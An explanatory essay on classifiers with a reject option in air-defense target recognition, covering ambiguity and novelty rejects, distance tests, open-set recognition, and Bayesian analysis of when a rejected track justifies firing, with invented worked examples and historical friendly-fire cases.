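Most of the technical literature distinguishes two kinds of reject rather than four. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity from novelty and counts broken sensors as one source of novelty. That is mathematically reasonable, since a corrupted signal also differs from the training data. It is less helpful to a crew, who would repair a sensor but investigate a strange aircraft. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) adds deliberate disguise. In the military aid it describes, a high value for "unknown" may mean that the evidence conflicts, that the database lacks the target's signature, or that the target is altering its signature to hide its identity.

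### Chow's rule for ambiguity

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for ambiguity in 1970. For each type in the library, the recognizer estimates a posterior probability, meaning the probability that the object is of that type given what the sensor recorded. It picks the type with the largest one, *p*, and compares the expected cost of giving that name with the cost of giving none. Suppose a wrong name costs *E*, a reject costs *R* and a right name costs nothing. Naming the type then costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, so the recognizer should answer only if that is less than *R*, or in other words if

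*p* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

If a reject is counted as a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 80 percent. The recognizer does not need a precise value for *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the probability is known to exceed 80 percent, the decision is the same whether it is above 88 percent or above 96.

Errors are rarely equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of the rule: reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from rejecting. Suppose the only two types are fighter and airliner, and the loss is 1 for a reject, 10 for calling an airliner a fighter, and 4 for calling a fighter an airliner. The recognizer should then return "fighter" only when the probability of a fighter is above 90 percent, and "airliner"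 only when the probability of an airliner is above 75 percent.

The penalty for a reject also rises as the aircraft approaches. With ten minutes left, a reject may only mean another check, but with fifteen seconds left it may lose the ship its last chance to defend itself. A higher penalty means a lower threshold for answering, so a recognizer with a fixed threshold will probably answer too readily early in an approach or reject too often late in it.

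Designers who do not want to assign a numerical penalty to a mistaken shootdown can set limits on performance instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes two such methods. A recognizer can answer as often as possible while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit, or it can minimize that error rate while answering at least a set share of cases. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, likewise let commanders state constraints on performance without specifying a penalty for every error.

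*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not guaranteed to give the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the estimates of the posterior probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Turnbaugh's Air Force dissertation, *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System* (2009), instead uses the gap between the two best similarity scores. In one example, the two best scores are 0.48 and 0.42 and the worst is 0.01, so the gap is 0.06 and the full range is 0.47. The recognizer names the best-scoring candidate if the designer requires a gap of 10 percent of the range (0.047), but declines to answer if the designer requires 20 percent (0.094).

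Like softmax percentages, the gap can show a clear leader even for an object that resembles nothing in the library.

### Distance tests for novelty

To detect novelty, a recognizer has to measure how well the best type fits. The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the steps. Designers run the training examples through the recognizer and record the features it computes, which in a neural network are the numbers just before the final scores. They average the features of each type to get its center, μ. They also compute a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the features vary around the centers and how far they vary together. For a new object with features *x*, the software then calculates

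*r*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

for each type and takes the smallest result. If it exceeds a cutoff, the software issues a novelty reject. Dividing by the normal variation means that a small departure counts for a lot in a feature that hardly varies, and for little in one that varies widely.

Müller and Hein follow the common practice of setting the cutoff so that 95 percent of known objects pass, which means that one known object in twenty gets a novelty reject by mistake. An earlier Air Force method that Turnbaugh describes uses a separate cutoff for each type, usually the largest distance among that type's correctly identified training examples. Turnbaugh notes that tuning such cutoffs properly requires examples of out-of-library objects, and designers can only guess what those will be.

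### A distant object with 99 percent confidence

A small invented case shows why a recognizer needs both tests. The recognizer distinguishes two types, fighter and airliner, using two features, *x* and *y*. Fighters cluster around (3, 1) and airliners around (1, 1). Within each type, the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary squared distance. If both types are equally common, a softmax classifier with plenty of training data will learn scores equivalent to 3*x* + *y* − 5 for fighter and *x* + *y* − 1 for airliner. The Chow threshold is 80 percent. The cutoff for the squared distance is 5.99, which accepts 95 percent of each type.

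| Features (*x*, *y*) | Highest confidence | Smallest squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), an average fighter | 88% fighter | 0 | "Fighter" |
| (2, 1) | 50%, a tie | 1 | Ambiguity reject |
| (4.3, 9) | 99% fighter | 65.7 | Novelty reject |
| (2, 9) | 50%, a tie | 65 | Fails both tests |

The object at (4.3, 9) scores 16.9 for fighter and 12.3 for airliner. The difference of 4.6 makes fighter about 99 times as likely as airliner, so the classifier gives fighter a probability of 99 percent. But the object's squared distance from the fighter center is 1.3² + 8², or 65.7, which is eleven times the cutoff. The classifier gives this object a higher probability of being a fighter than it gives an exactly average fighter. Raising the Chow threshold to 95 percent would make the results worse, because the recognizer would then reject the average fighter and still accept the distant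 object.

The second feature, *y*, is the cause. Fighters and airliners have the same average *y*, so it doesn't help separate them, and the classifier adds it equally to both scores.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved something similar for a very common kind of neural network, whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Under a mild condition, as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100 percent. A reject option based on confidence will not catch such inputs. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a remedy,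 which is to add a class whose score overtakes the others far from the training data.

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, compute both kinds of reject with one procedure, conformal prediction. For each type, the software assumes the object belongs to it and computes the share of known examples that are at least as unusual as the object would be under that assumption. It keeps every type for which that share exceeds a chosen level, ε. If one type remains, that is the answer. If two remain, the result is an ambiguity reject, and if none remains, a novelty reject.

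With distance from the center as the measure and ε at 0.05, the software keeps neither type for the object at (4.3, 9) and both types for the one at (2, 1). It keeps both even for the average fighter, because about 14 percent of airliners lie at least as far from the airliner center as that fighter does. Raising ε to 0.2 leaves the average fighter with one type, but the software will then discard an object's true type one time in five. These error rates hold only if new objects come from the same mix as the old ones, and a new type of aircraft breaks that condition.

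### Open-space risk

In 2013 Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem of unfamiliar objects a formal statement. They began with the fact that a linear classifier divides the space of possible features with a flat boundary and gives one name to everything on the same side, however far away. They called the region far from any training example open space. Open-space risk is the share of a type's territory that lies there:

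open-space risk = (open space that receives the type's name) ÷ (all space that receives the type's name).

Without a distance test, the invented recognizer returns "fighter" when *x* is above about 2.7, where its confidence passes the 80 percent threshold. Within a circle of radius 100 around the data, this region has an area of about 15,600. Only about 11 of that lies within the fighter distance cutoff. Applying the cutoff stops the recognizer from returning "fighter" in the rest, which is well over 99 percent of the region.

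A recognizer could eliminate open-space risk by never naming anything, so Scheirer and colleagues defined open-set recognition as minimizing the sum of that risk and a weighted measure of errors on the training data. They contrasted this with the ordinary reject option, which deals with doubt about a particular sample and not with samples from outside the known classes.

Their own algorithm adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that only objects in the slab between the two receive the name. In the invented case, a slab from *x* = 2.7 to *x* = 5.5 would cut the fighter territory by about 96 percent, but the object at (4.3, 9) would still be inside because a slab has no limit in the *y* direction. Scheirer and colleagues called the algorithm a step toward a solution, which seems fair.

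### How the methods stand now

The older techniques are still in use. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports in its review of the field that simple scoring rules remain competitive with elaborate ones, and that recognizers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to reject unknown ones better. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), which recognizes targets from radar range profiles under jamming, rejects unknown targets with OpenMax, an established method that also relies on distance from the known classes.

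The Mahalanobis test has improved, but it still accepts many unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein tried it on photographs of things outside the networks' training classes, with the cutoff set to pass 95 percent of known images. One strong network wrongly accepted 58.2 percent of the unfamiliar images, while a comparable one accepted 31.3 percent. They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more in the first network than the method assumes. Dividing each vector by its length before measuring distance helped consistently across 44 networks. The lowest rate of wrong acceptance on these photographs was 18.4 percent.

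Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no refinement of this kind can fully succeed. A classifier learns whatever separates its known classes, and that may not include what sets a new class apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis test scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the known classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. The distance test worked in the invented case only because the recognizer still recorded *y*, which a neural network might have discarded because it did not help separate the known classes.

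Confidence tests also did badly. When set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, they accepted an average of more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks. Adding an "anything else" class during training worked only for objects similar to the extra examples. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra examples, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks did better, but even the largest left more than 5 percent of error that no distance or confidence test could remove.

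These experiments used photographs and text, and radar features may behave differently. But the argument does not depend on the sensor. A recognizer that has learned only to separate fighters from airliners may well lack the features that would show that a new drone is neither.

Researchers disagree about whether to combine the two kinds of test. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that distance tests were better at catching unfamiliar inputs and confidence tests were better at catching wrong answers, and suggested using them together. Li and colleagues added the two scores together and found no consistent gain. It is probably better to run both tests and show the operator each result separately, because a sum hides which test the object failed.

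### Poor data and faults that look like novelty

A bad recording of a familiar aircraft can land far from every class center and set off the distance test, so the recognizer rejects it. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) shows that a model may assign a probability close to 1 to "none of the known classes" when the input is a badly corrupted example of a known class.

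Their remedy uses a separate estimate of the recording's quality. A clean recording of an unfamiliar object fits one small region of the feature space, whereas a corrupted recording fits many. The software measures this spread on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by the probability that the object belongs to none of the known classes. A high product means the reject probably comes from poor data, and the system can take another sample or pass the case to a person. If the quality estimate is reliable, a display could then distinguish an unfamiliar object from a poor recording.

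Changing the equipment can have the same effect as a bad recording. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters by small quirks in their signals, warns that a new receiver shifts the features and can make existing reject thresholds unreliable. A ship's crew that replaces a radar component may therefore need to reset the thresholds, even if the aircraft in the library have not changed.

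A complete sensor failure may not trigger a reject. Müller and Hein explain that plain black or single-color images often pass the standard Mahalanobis test because they produce short feature vectors, which in some networks lie close to the known classes. A blank image from a dead sensor could pass for the same reason. It is safest to catch such faults before the recognizer runs, by checking that every input is present, recent and within its normal range. Hendrickx and colleagues call this kind of filter a separated rejector, and one advantage is that the reason for each reject is clear.

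### Taking several looks at one track

Air defenders usually see an aircraft more than once, and repeated looks can settle an ambiguity. By Bayes' rule, each independent look multiplies the odds between two types. Suppose the odds start even and every look favors the fighter by two to one. The probability of a fighter rises to 67, 80, 89 and then 94 percent, so a recognizer with a 90 percent threshold would decline to answer after the first three looks and answer after the fourth. In practice, some looks will favor the other type and move the odds back.

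Five looks from the same angle within one second may contain little more evidence than one, and multiplying the odds as if the looks were independent makes the recognizer overconfident. Albrecht allowed for this by varying the correlation between looks when comparing recognizers. Turnbaugh notes that a target's radar signature can change greatly with a small change in viewing angle. A turn by the aircraft, or a second radar some distance away, may therefore help more than another minute of looks from the same angle.

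Some sensor reports will also be wrong. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* simulates a sensor that identifies targets by their radar emissions and reports the wrong emitter three times in ten. Each report assigns 0.8 of the belief to the target types that carry the reported emitter and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, so that a single false report can't permanently rule out the right type.

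A recognizer cannot correctly name a novel aircraft by taking more looks, because its library doesn't contain that aircraft, and the extra looks may lead it to a wrong name. In the invented case, one look at an object that keeps appearing at (2.1, 9) gives 55 percent for fighter, a clear ambiguity reject under Chow's rule. If the recognizer multiplies the odds from 23 such looks, it reaches 99 percent for fighter. A recognizer should therefore apply the distance test to each look before combining them.

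Further looks can show whether a novelty reject was a mistake. If later looks fall close to the fighter center, the first was probably a bad recording. If they all fall near (2.1, 9), random noise is unlikely to be the cause. A steady fault in the radar could produce the same pattern, though, and only a different sensor would rule that out. Identifying the aircraft then requires another source, such as an interceptor pilot or a radio reply.

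## What a reject says about whether a track is hostile

The recognizer has declined to name the aircraft off the port, and the crew want to know how likely it is to be hostile. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule from the mix of friendly, neutral and hostile aircraft in the sky and how often the recognizer rejects each kind. All the numbers in the worked example below are invented.

### The same reject on a quiet day and in a raid

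Suppose the recognizer rejects 10 percent of friendly aircraft, 40 percent of neutral ones and 50 percent of hostile ones. The friendly rate is low because the designers could record as many of their own side's aircraft as they liked. In Case A, a quiet day, 90 of every 100 tracks are friendly and 5 are hostile. In Case B, a raid, 20 are friendly and 75 are hostile.

| | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Hostile share |
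|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (A), all tracks | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Quiet day (A), rejected tracks | 9 | 2 | 2.5 | 18.5% |
| Raid (B), all tracks | 20 | 5 | 75 | 75% |
| Raid (B), rejected tracks | 2 | 2 | 37.5 | 90.4% |

For the quiet day, Bayes' rule gives

P(hostile | reject) = P(reject | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ P(reject) = 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.135 = 0.185.

The operator sees the same output from the same equipment in both cases. On the quiet day, more than four in five rejected tracks are still friendly or neutral. The recognizer rejects half of the hostile aircraft and a tenth of the friendly ones, but there are far more friendly aircraft.

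In a combat identification example, *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) treats "unknown" as a separate identity, as the shorter lists in doctrine do. In the calculation here, "unknown" has no probability of its own, because every rejected aircraft belongs to one of the other three groups.

### The probability at which firing becomes the better choice

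Whether to fire also depends on what each mistake costs. Let *C_w* be the cost of a wrongful engagement, meaning a shot at a friendly or neutral aircraft, and *C_l* the cost of a leaker. If the probability that the track is hostile is *p*, firing costs (1 − *p*) × *C_w* on average and holding fire costs *p* × *C_l*. Firing is cheaper when *p* is above

*p** = *C_w* / (*C_w* + *C_l*).

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives the general form of this result, in which the rule with the lowest average loss compares the strength of the evidence with a fixed threshold.

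If a wrongful engagement is four times as bad as a leaker, the threshold *p** is 0.8. The crew should then hold fire on the quiet day, when 18.5 percent of rejected tracks are hostile, and fire in the raid, when 90.4 percent are. These choices also minimize total harm, counting a leaker as 1 and a wrongful engagement as 4. Firing at every rejected track in the raid causes 4 wrongful engagements, for a total of 16, while holding fire lets 37.5 attackers through, for a total of 37.5. On the quiet day, the total is 44 for firing and 2.5 for holding fire.

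Before the recognizer ran, a track in the raid had a 75 percent chance of being hostile. That is below the threshold for firing, so the crew should have held fire. When the recognizer failed to name the aircraft, the chance rose above the threshold.

The formula assumes that interceptor missiles are free and never miss. Misses don't change the threshold, because a missile that hits half the time halves both the harm of firing at a friend and the benefit of firing at an attacker. The missile's price does change it. If a missile that always hits costs *m*, the threshold rises to (*C_w* + *m*) / (*C_w* + *C_l*), which is above 100 percent when the missile costs more than the damage a leaker would do. This is true of a cheap decoy, so the crew should let it pass even if they are certain that it is hostile. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives conditions for a table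 of costs like this one to be reasonable. The decoy violates the most basic condition, that a wrong decision should cost more than a right one.

### New friendly drones reverse the decision

Now suppose an allied unit joins the defense with drones that are not in the library, and the friendly reject rate rises from 10 to 60 percent. That would happen if about 11 of the 20 friendly tracks in the raid were new drones and the recognizer rejected all of them. The rejected tracks are now 12 friendly, 2 neutral and 37.5 hostile. The hostile share is 72.8 percent, which is below the threshold, so the crew should hold fire.

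The enemy and the recognizer have not changed, but a crew who learned last week to fire at rejected tracks would now be making a mistake, and nothing on the screen would warn them. Firing becomes the wrong decision once the friendly reject rate rises above about 37 percent, well before it reaches 60 percent.

Military forces sometimes fail to identify friendly drones. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, and both missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) cites a German report that the drone was flying with its transponder off and that the ship had asked nearby allies about it before firing. A month earlier, defenders at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, may have made the opposite mistake. Preliminary reports described in *Drone that killed US troops may have been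 mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) suggested that they mistook an attacking drone for one of their own returning to base.

However, the new drones also expose a weakness in the calculation, which assigns the same loss of 4 to every wrongful engagement. If losing an uncrewed drone counts as 1 instead, firing at all the rejected tracks gives a loss of about 22.7, compared with 37.5 for holding fire, so firing is again the better choice. Holding fire is right only if losing a friendly drone is more than 2.3 times as bad as letting an attacker through. A commander who can tell drones from crewed aircraft should set separate thresholds for them, much as a brigade may already set separate weapons control statuses.

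### The likelihood ratio of a reject

The effect of a reject is easier to see in odds. The likelihood ratio of a reject is the hostile reject rate divided by the friendly reject rate. Before the drones arrive, this ratio is 50 ÷ 10, or 5. On the quiet day, the odds of hostile to friendly start at 5 to 90, and a reject multiplies them by 5 to give 25 to 90, the same proportion as the 2.5 and 9 in the table. After the drones arrive, the ratio is 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83, so a reject slightly reduces the odds that the track is hostile.

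A "don't know" is no evidence either way only if the ratio is exactly 1, meaning the recognizer rejects hostile and friendly aircraft equally often. There is no general reason to expect this. In the raid, a reject raised the probability that an aircraft was hostile from 75 to 90.4 percent before the drones arrived, but lowered it from 75 to 72.8 percent afterward.

The ratio for hostile aircraft against all others also depends on how many neutral aircraft are flying, because neutrals have their own reject rate. It is 4.3 on the quiet day and 3.1 in the original raid, so a manufacturer can't give a single value in the manual that holds everywhere.

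The reason for the reject matters too. Suppose the 10 percent reject rate for friendly aircraft consists of 8 percent ambiguity rejects and 2 percent novelty rejects, and the 50 percent rate for hostile aircraft consists of 10 percent ambiguity and 40 percent novelty. The ratio of hostile to friendly rates is then only 1.25 for an ambiguity reject but 20 for a novelty reject. A display that shows "no name" for both gives the crew only an average of the two ratios. When the new drones arrive, the ratio for a novelty reject falls from 20 to about 0.7, so it changes from strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile to weak evidence that it is friendly.

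A force can estimate the friendly rate by flying its own aircraft past the radar and counting. The hostile rate is much harder to estimate because the aircraft most likely to be rejected are the ones nobody has recorded. For comparison, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* tested forensic examiners on whether two spent cartridge cases came from the same gun, using pairs for which the right answer was known. It found that a definite answer justified a more than 100-fold increase in the odds. A ratio of 100, far above the reject's ratio of 5, would take a track on the quiet day from 5 percent to 84 percent, which is above the firing threshold.

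### Base rates in real campaigns

The quiet day resembles a war in which one side controls the air. In *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of its 1993 report, the Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that an unidentified aircraft picked at random in such a war is likely to be friendly. A missing IFF reply is therefore even weaker grounds for firing.

Friendly tracks can outnumber hostile ones by far more than in the invented case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 to 1. If one of these objects, picked at random, produced a reject with a likelihood ratio of 5, the chance that it was an enemy missile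 would be about 0.1 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take a likelihood ratio of more than 18,000.

This overstates the difficulty, because a crew does not draw objects at random and a ballistic missile's path usually identifies it. But Patriot batteries killed three coalition aircrew. The Defense Science Board noted that 60 batteries had probably had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur. Friendly fire remains a risk. An American fighter shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026 amid Iranian drone and missile threats, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026).

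The relevant mix of friendly and hostile tracks is the one that reaches the recognizer after other checks have removed many of the friendly ones. Suppose 1,000 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft are flying. If IFF clears 99 percent of the friendly ones, 10 remain and an uncleared track has an even chance of being hostile. If IFF clears only 90 percent, 100 remain and the chance is 9 percent. The probability that a rejected track is hostile therefore depends on how well IFF works, even if the recognizer stays the same. The Defense Science Board judged that the IFF in use in 2003 performed "very poorly".

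Crews also form their own impression of the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993) reports that air defense gunners in training exercises were much more likely to call an aircraft hostile if "hostile" aircraft had just attacked them. They weren't taught to do this. It is partly sensible, since one attacker makes another more likely, but a recent attack is a poor guide to how many friendly aircraft are returning.

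### Fewest friendly-fire losses and fewest losses

A commander can prevent all friendly fire by forbidding firing. An earlier Defense Science Board (1996) task force on combat identification used this extreme to argue that minimizing friendly-fire casualties and minimizing total casualties are usually different goals. It plotted losses against the rules of engagement. If a force never fires, friendly fire causes no losses but the enemy causes many, and if it fires at everything, the reverse happens. Total losses are lowest somewhere in between, where some friendly fire still occurs. The task force acknowledged that no commander has these curves and that choosing the point takes judgment.

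The invented raid has the same structure. Holding fire on rejected tracks lets 37.5 leakers through and causes no wrongful engagements, while firing causes 4 wrongful engagements and lets no leakers through. If both kinds of loss count equally, *p** is 50 percent and the crew should fire, even after the new drones arrive, because 14 wrongful engagements are still fewer than 37.5 leakers. The decision reversed earlier only because the example made a wrongful engagement four times as bad as a leaker. A commander who holds fire after the drones arrive accepts 37.5 leakers to avoid 14 wrongful engagements, and must be able to defend that choice.

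One reason for the heavier weight is the effect on troops. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a report by congressional analysts, says friendly fire damages morale and cohesion far more than a similar loss to the enemy, and can make troops too cautious to fight well. Some military analysts it cites thought these hidden effects could exceed the direct loss. Another reason is that friendly fire between allies can strain an alliance when it is most needed. But the report's historical review found no case in which friendly fire had clearly reversed the outcome of a battle, and the report calls the relative weight of the two kinds of casualty a policy question that is hard even to discuss dispassionately. These arguments seem to support a ratio above 1, but none supports 4 in particular.

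How strongly a reject suggests that a track is hostile depends on the enemy, as the 1991 Gulf War shows. According to the Defense Science Board, a coalition fighter could fire only if the target gave no IFF reply, a sensor positively indicated an enemy, and an outside source such as an AWACS radar aircraft agreed. Friendly fire hit no aircraft in that war. But few enemy aircraft came up to fight, so surface-to-air missile crews could hold their fire. The Board's task force thought friendly fire against aircraft could have become a serious problem if they had not. The rule also kept F/A-18s that lacked the required equipment out of the air-to-air battle. Critics later alleged that strict identification rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and shoot down an American jet, though the Pentagon believed a surface-to-air missile had hit the jet.

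The task force argued that better identification reduces friendly-fire losses under any given rules for firing, so a commander can loosen the rules and lose fewer people to the enemy as well. In the invented raid, adding the new drones to the library would bring the friendly reject rate back toward 10 percent and make it reasonable to fire at rejected tracks again.

### How much the disputed costs matter

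*Fundamental Laws of Binary Classification* (2022) notes that the harm assigned to each error and the starting probabilities in such thresholds are often "educated guesses". Instead of naming an exact ratio of harms, a commander can ask how bad a wrongful engagement would have to be for holding fire to be the better choice.

| Case | Chance that a rejected track is hostile | Fire if a wrongful engagement is less bad than |
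|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 18.5% | 0.23 leakers |
| Raid | 90.4% | 9.4 leakers |
| Raid with new friendly drones | 72.8% | 2.7 leakers |

Whether the ratio is 3 or 8 matters only for cases near the threshold, so commanders who disagree about it will still agree about the quiet day and the original raid.

The target's value can change the threshold greatly. An attacker that reaches an aircraft carrier may destroy far more than one aircraft. If a leaker is ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement, *p** falls to 9 percent, and the carrier's defenders should fire at rejected tracks even on the quiet day. About four in five of their targets would then be friendly or neutral. Few commanders would accept that result, which is a strong reason to keep friendly aircraft away from the carrier or make them prove who they are. If later defenses over a wide area stop three of every four leakers, the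 expected harm from letting one past falls to a quarter, the 4-to-1 ratio becomes 16 to 1, and *p** rises to 94 percent. Holding fire is then right even in the original raid. This is why carrier and area defenders make opposite presumptions about unidentified aircraft.

According to a Pentagon diagram in *Avoiding Fratricide*, a shooter who feels safe waits until almost certain that the target is an enemy, while one in grave danger fires unless almost certain that it is not. This matches a firing threshold that falls as the harm expected from a leaker rises, except that the shooter's fear determines how much harm is expected, and that fear may be misplaced.

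A commander can cap the share of friendly aircraft that a rule may endanger instead of estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be. Designers can cap a recognizer's error rate in a similar way. *Detecting a target with quantum entanglement* (2020) calls this approach, the Neyman–Pearson method, a more practical way to handle mistakes that aren't equally serious. But it ignores the proportion of hostile to friendly aircraft in the sky. Firing at every reject endangers 10 percent of friendly aircraft both on the quiet day and in the original raid, so a 5 percent cap forbids it in both and a 15 percent cap allows it in both.

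### The value of waiting

The threshold applies if the crew must fire now or not at all. The aircraft off the port is still minutes away, so there may be time for another check. Suppose an interceptor pilot can look at each rejected track and judge correctly nine times in ten whether it is hostile.

In the original raid, firing at once at all 41.5 rejected tracks gives a loss of 16. If the crew wait and fire only when the pilot reports an enemy, they let 3.75 attackers through and make 0.4 wrongful engagements, for a combined loss of 5.35. Waiting is much better, even though the probability that a track was hostile was already above the firing threshold, unless more than about 32 percent of the attackers would get through during the delay. Doctrine accepts more risk in mass attacks, which makes the most sense when waiting would let that many through.

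On the quiet day, the same check alone would not change the crew's decision to hold fire. A report of "hostile" raises the probability that the track is hostile from 18.5 to 67 percent, which is still below the 80 percent needed to fire. A second independent check that agreed would raise it to 95 percent. The Gulf War rule requiring several sources makes sense because one piece of hostile evidence is often not enough when most aircraft are friendly.

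Crews with longer-range weapons have more time to make such checks, although their targets are harder to see at a distance. *Avoiding Fratricide* reports that in air defense training, the crews of the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors. A Vulcan gun crew could not engage an approaching jet until it was almost on top of them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that many shooters in Gulf War friendly-fire incidents had been in no imminent danger and could have taken longer. But it cautioned that an army that fights each battle more slowly may lose the larger advantage of speed.

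### Errors that arrive together

So far the calculation has treated each track separately, but aircraft often fly in groups. Suppose the recognizer rejects all eight aircraft in a formation. If all eight are the same model and the library lacks that model, the eight rejects are one piece of evidence repeated, and the ratio is still about 5. Treating the rejects as independent would mean multiplying eight ratios of 5 together, which gives odds of almost 400,000 to 1 in favor of hostile.

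Linked errors also make it more likely that a mistake hits many aircraft at once. If each track has a 90.4 percent chance of being hostile, firing at eight unrelated tracks hits an average of 0.77 friendly or neutral aircraft. The average is the same for a formation of eight whose members all belong to the same side, but there is a 9.6 percent chance that all eight are friendly or neutral. Shooting down eight friendly aircraft may well be more than eight times as bad as shooting down one. If so, the crew need a higher threshold for firing at formations than at single tracks.

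### An enemy who knows the rule

An enemy can also change the reject rates on purpose. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* warns that an enemy who knew which features a recognizer uses could suppress or alter them, so designers keep those features secret. An attacker gains by being unrecognizable if crews always hold fire on rejected tracks. If crews always fire on them, an enemy may try to make the defenders shoot down their own aircraft by making those aircraft unrecognizable, for example by jamming the radar.

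In the raid with the new drones, crews hold fire because 72.8 percent of rejects are hostile, which is below the 80 percent threshold for firing. If the enemy altered all 75 of its aircraft so that the recognizer rejected every one, the share would rise to 84 percent, and crews who knew this would start firing. The enemy would do better to have just under 75 percent of its aircraft rejected, which would keep the hostile share of rejects below 80 percent. Crews would then hold fire on almost 56 unrecognized attackers instead of 37.5. The defenders can respond only if they notice the change, and they probably would not if they relied on a fixed rule and old reject rates.

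## Tests of recognizers that may decline to answer

The reject rates of 10 and 50 percent in the worked example are invented. To get real ones, testers have to show a recognizer many objects whose identity they already know, including some that its library lacks, and count how often it returns the right name, a wrong name or no name. They also have to keep separate counts for each side, because a reject rate for all objects together does not show whether a reject is evidence of an enemy or a friend.

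Many of the public tests use ground vehicles seen by radar, so their percentages do not apply directly to the aircraft off the port. They still show which figures a buyer should ask for.

### The Air Force Institute of Technology studies

Several doctoral students at the Air Force's graduate school in Ohio worked on the problem in the 2000s. One of them, Albrecht, compared two recognizers that used repeated looks at a target, could decline to identify it, and were sometimes tested on types outside their library. One modeled the looks as a connected sequence, and the other compared them with stored templates. In some cases, 25 percent of the possible threshold settings for the sequence model met all of the commander's performance limits, compared with 1 percent for the template model. Having more acceptable settings is valuable because field conditions will differ from test conditions, and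 a setting that barely meets the limits may soon fail them.

Friend's thesis, *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations*, gave one label to objects unlike anything in the library (novelty rejects) and another to objects that resembled more than one type in it (ambiguity rejects).

Turnbaugh built on this work and published enough counts for a reader to check the results separately for hostile and other vehicles. Radar flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida recorded each vehicle from all sides. Software turned the images into range profiles, which are graphs of echo strength along the radar's line of sight. The library held ten vehicle types, of which five were hostile: a Scud missile launcher, a Smerch rocket launcher, a T-72 tank, and the radar vehicle and launcher of the SA-6 air defense system. The other five were a Humvee,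 an M113 troop carrier and three trucks described as civilian.

Turnbaugh first made the recognizer name every profile. The most accurate version gave the right type 77 percent of the time. By its counts, it called 7.6 percent of the hostile profiles friendly and 10.8 percent of the friendly ones hostile, with civilian trucks counted as friendly. Turnbaugh then let the recognizer decline to answer when its two best matches scored almost the same, which is called an ambiguity reject. It declined 42 percent of the time. Among the profiles it still answered, it gave the right type for 91 percent, called 4.2 percent of the hostile profiles friendly and called 4.7 percent of the friendly ones hostile.

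### The price of an error and the price of a reject

Turnbaugh classed calling a hostile vehicle friendly, or a friendly one hostile, as a critical error, and capped the combined rate at 10 percent in the later tests. If half the vehicles are friendly, a recognizer could meet this cap while calling 19 percent of the friendly ones hostile, as long as it never called a hostile vehicle friendly. Mistaking one enemy vehicle for another was a non-critical error, capped at 20 percent, because it might only lead to a poor choice of weapon.

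The recognizer was scored on its accuracy on the profiles it answered, with no penalty for rejecting a profile. Such a score tends to rise when the recognizer rejects the hard profiles. Turnbaugh tried four reject thresholds, and the winning systems all used the highest.

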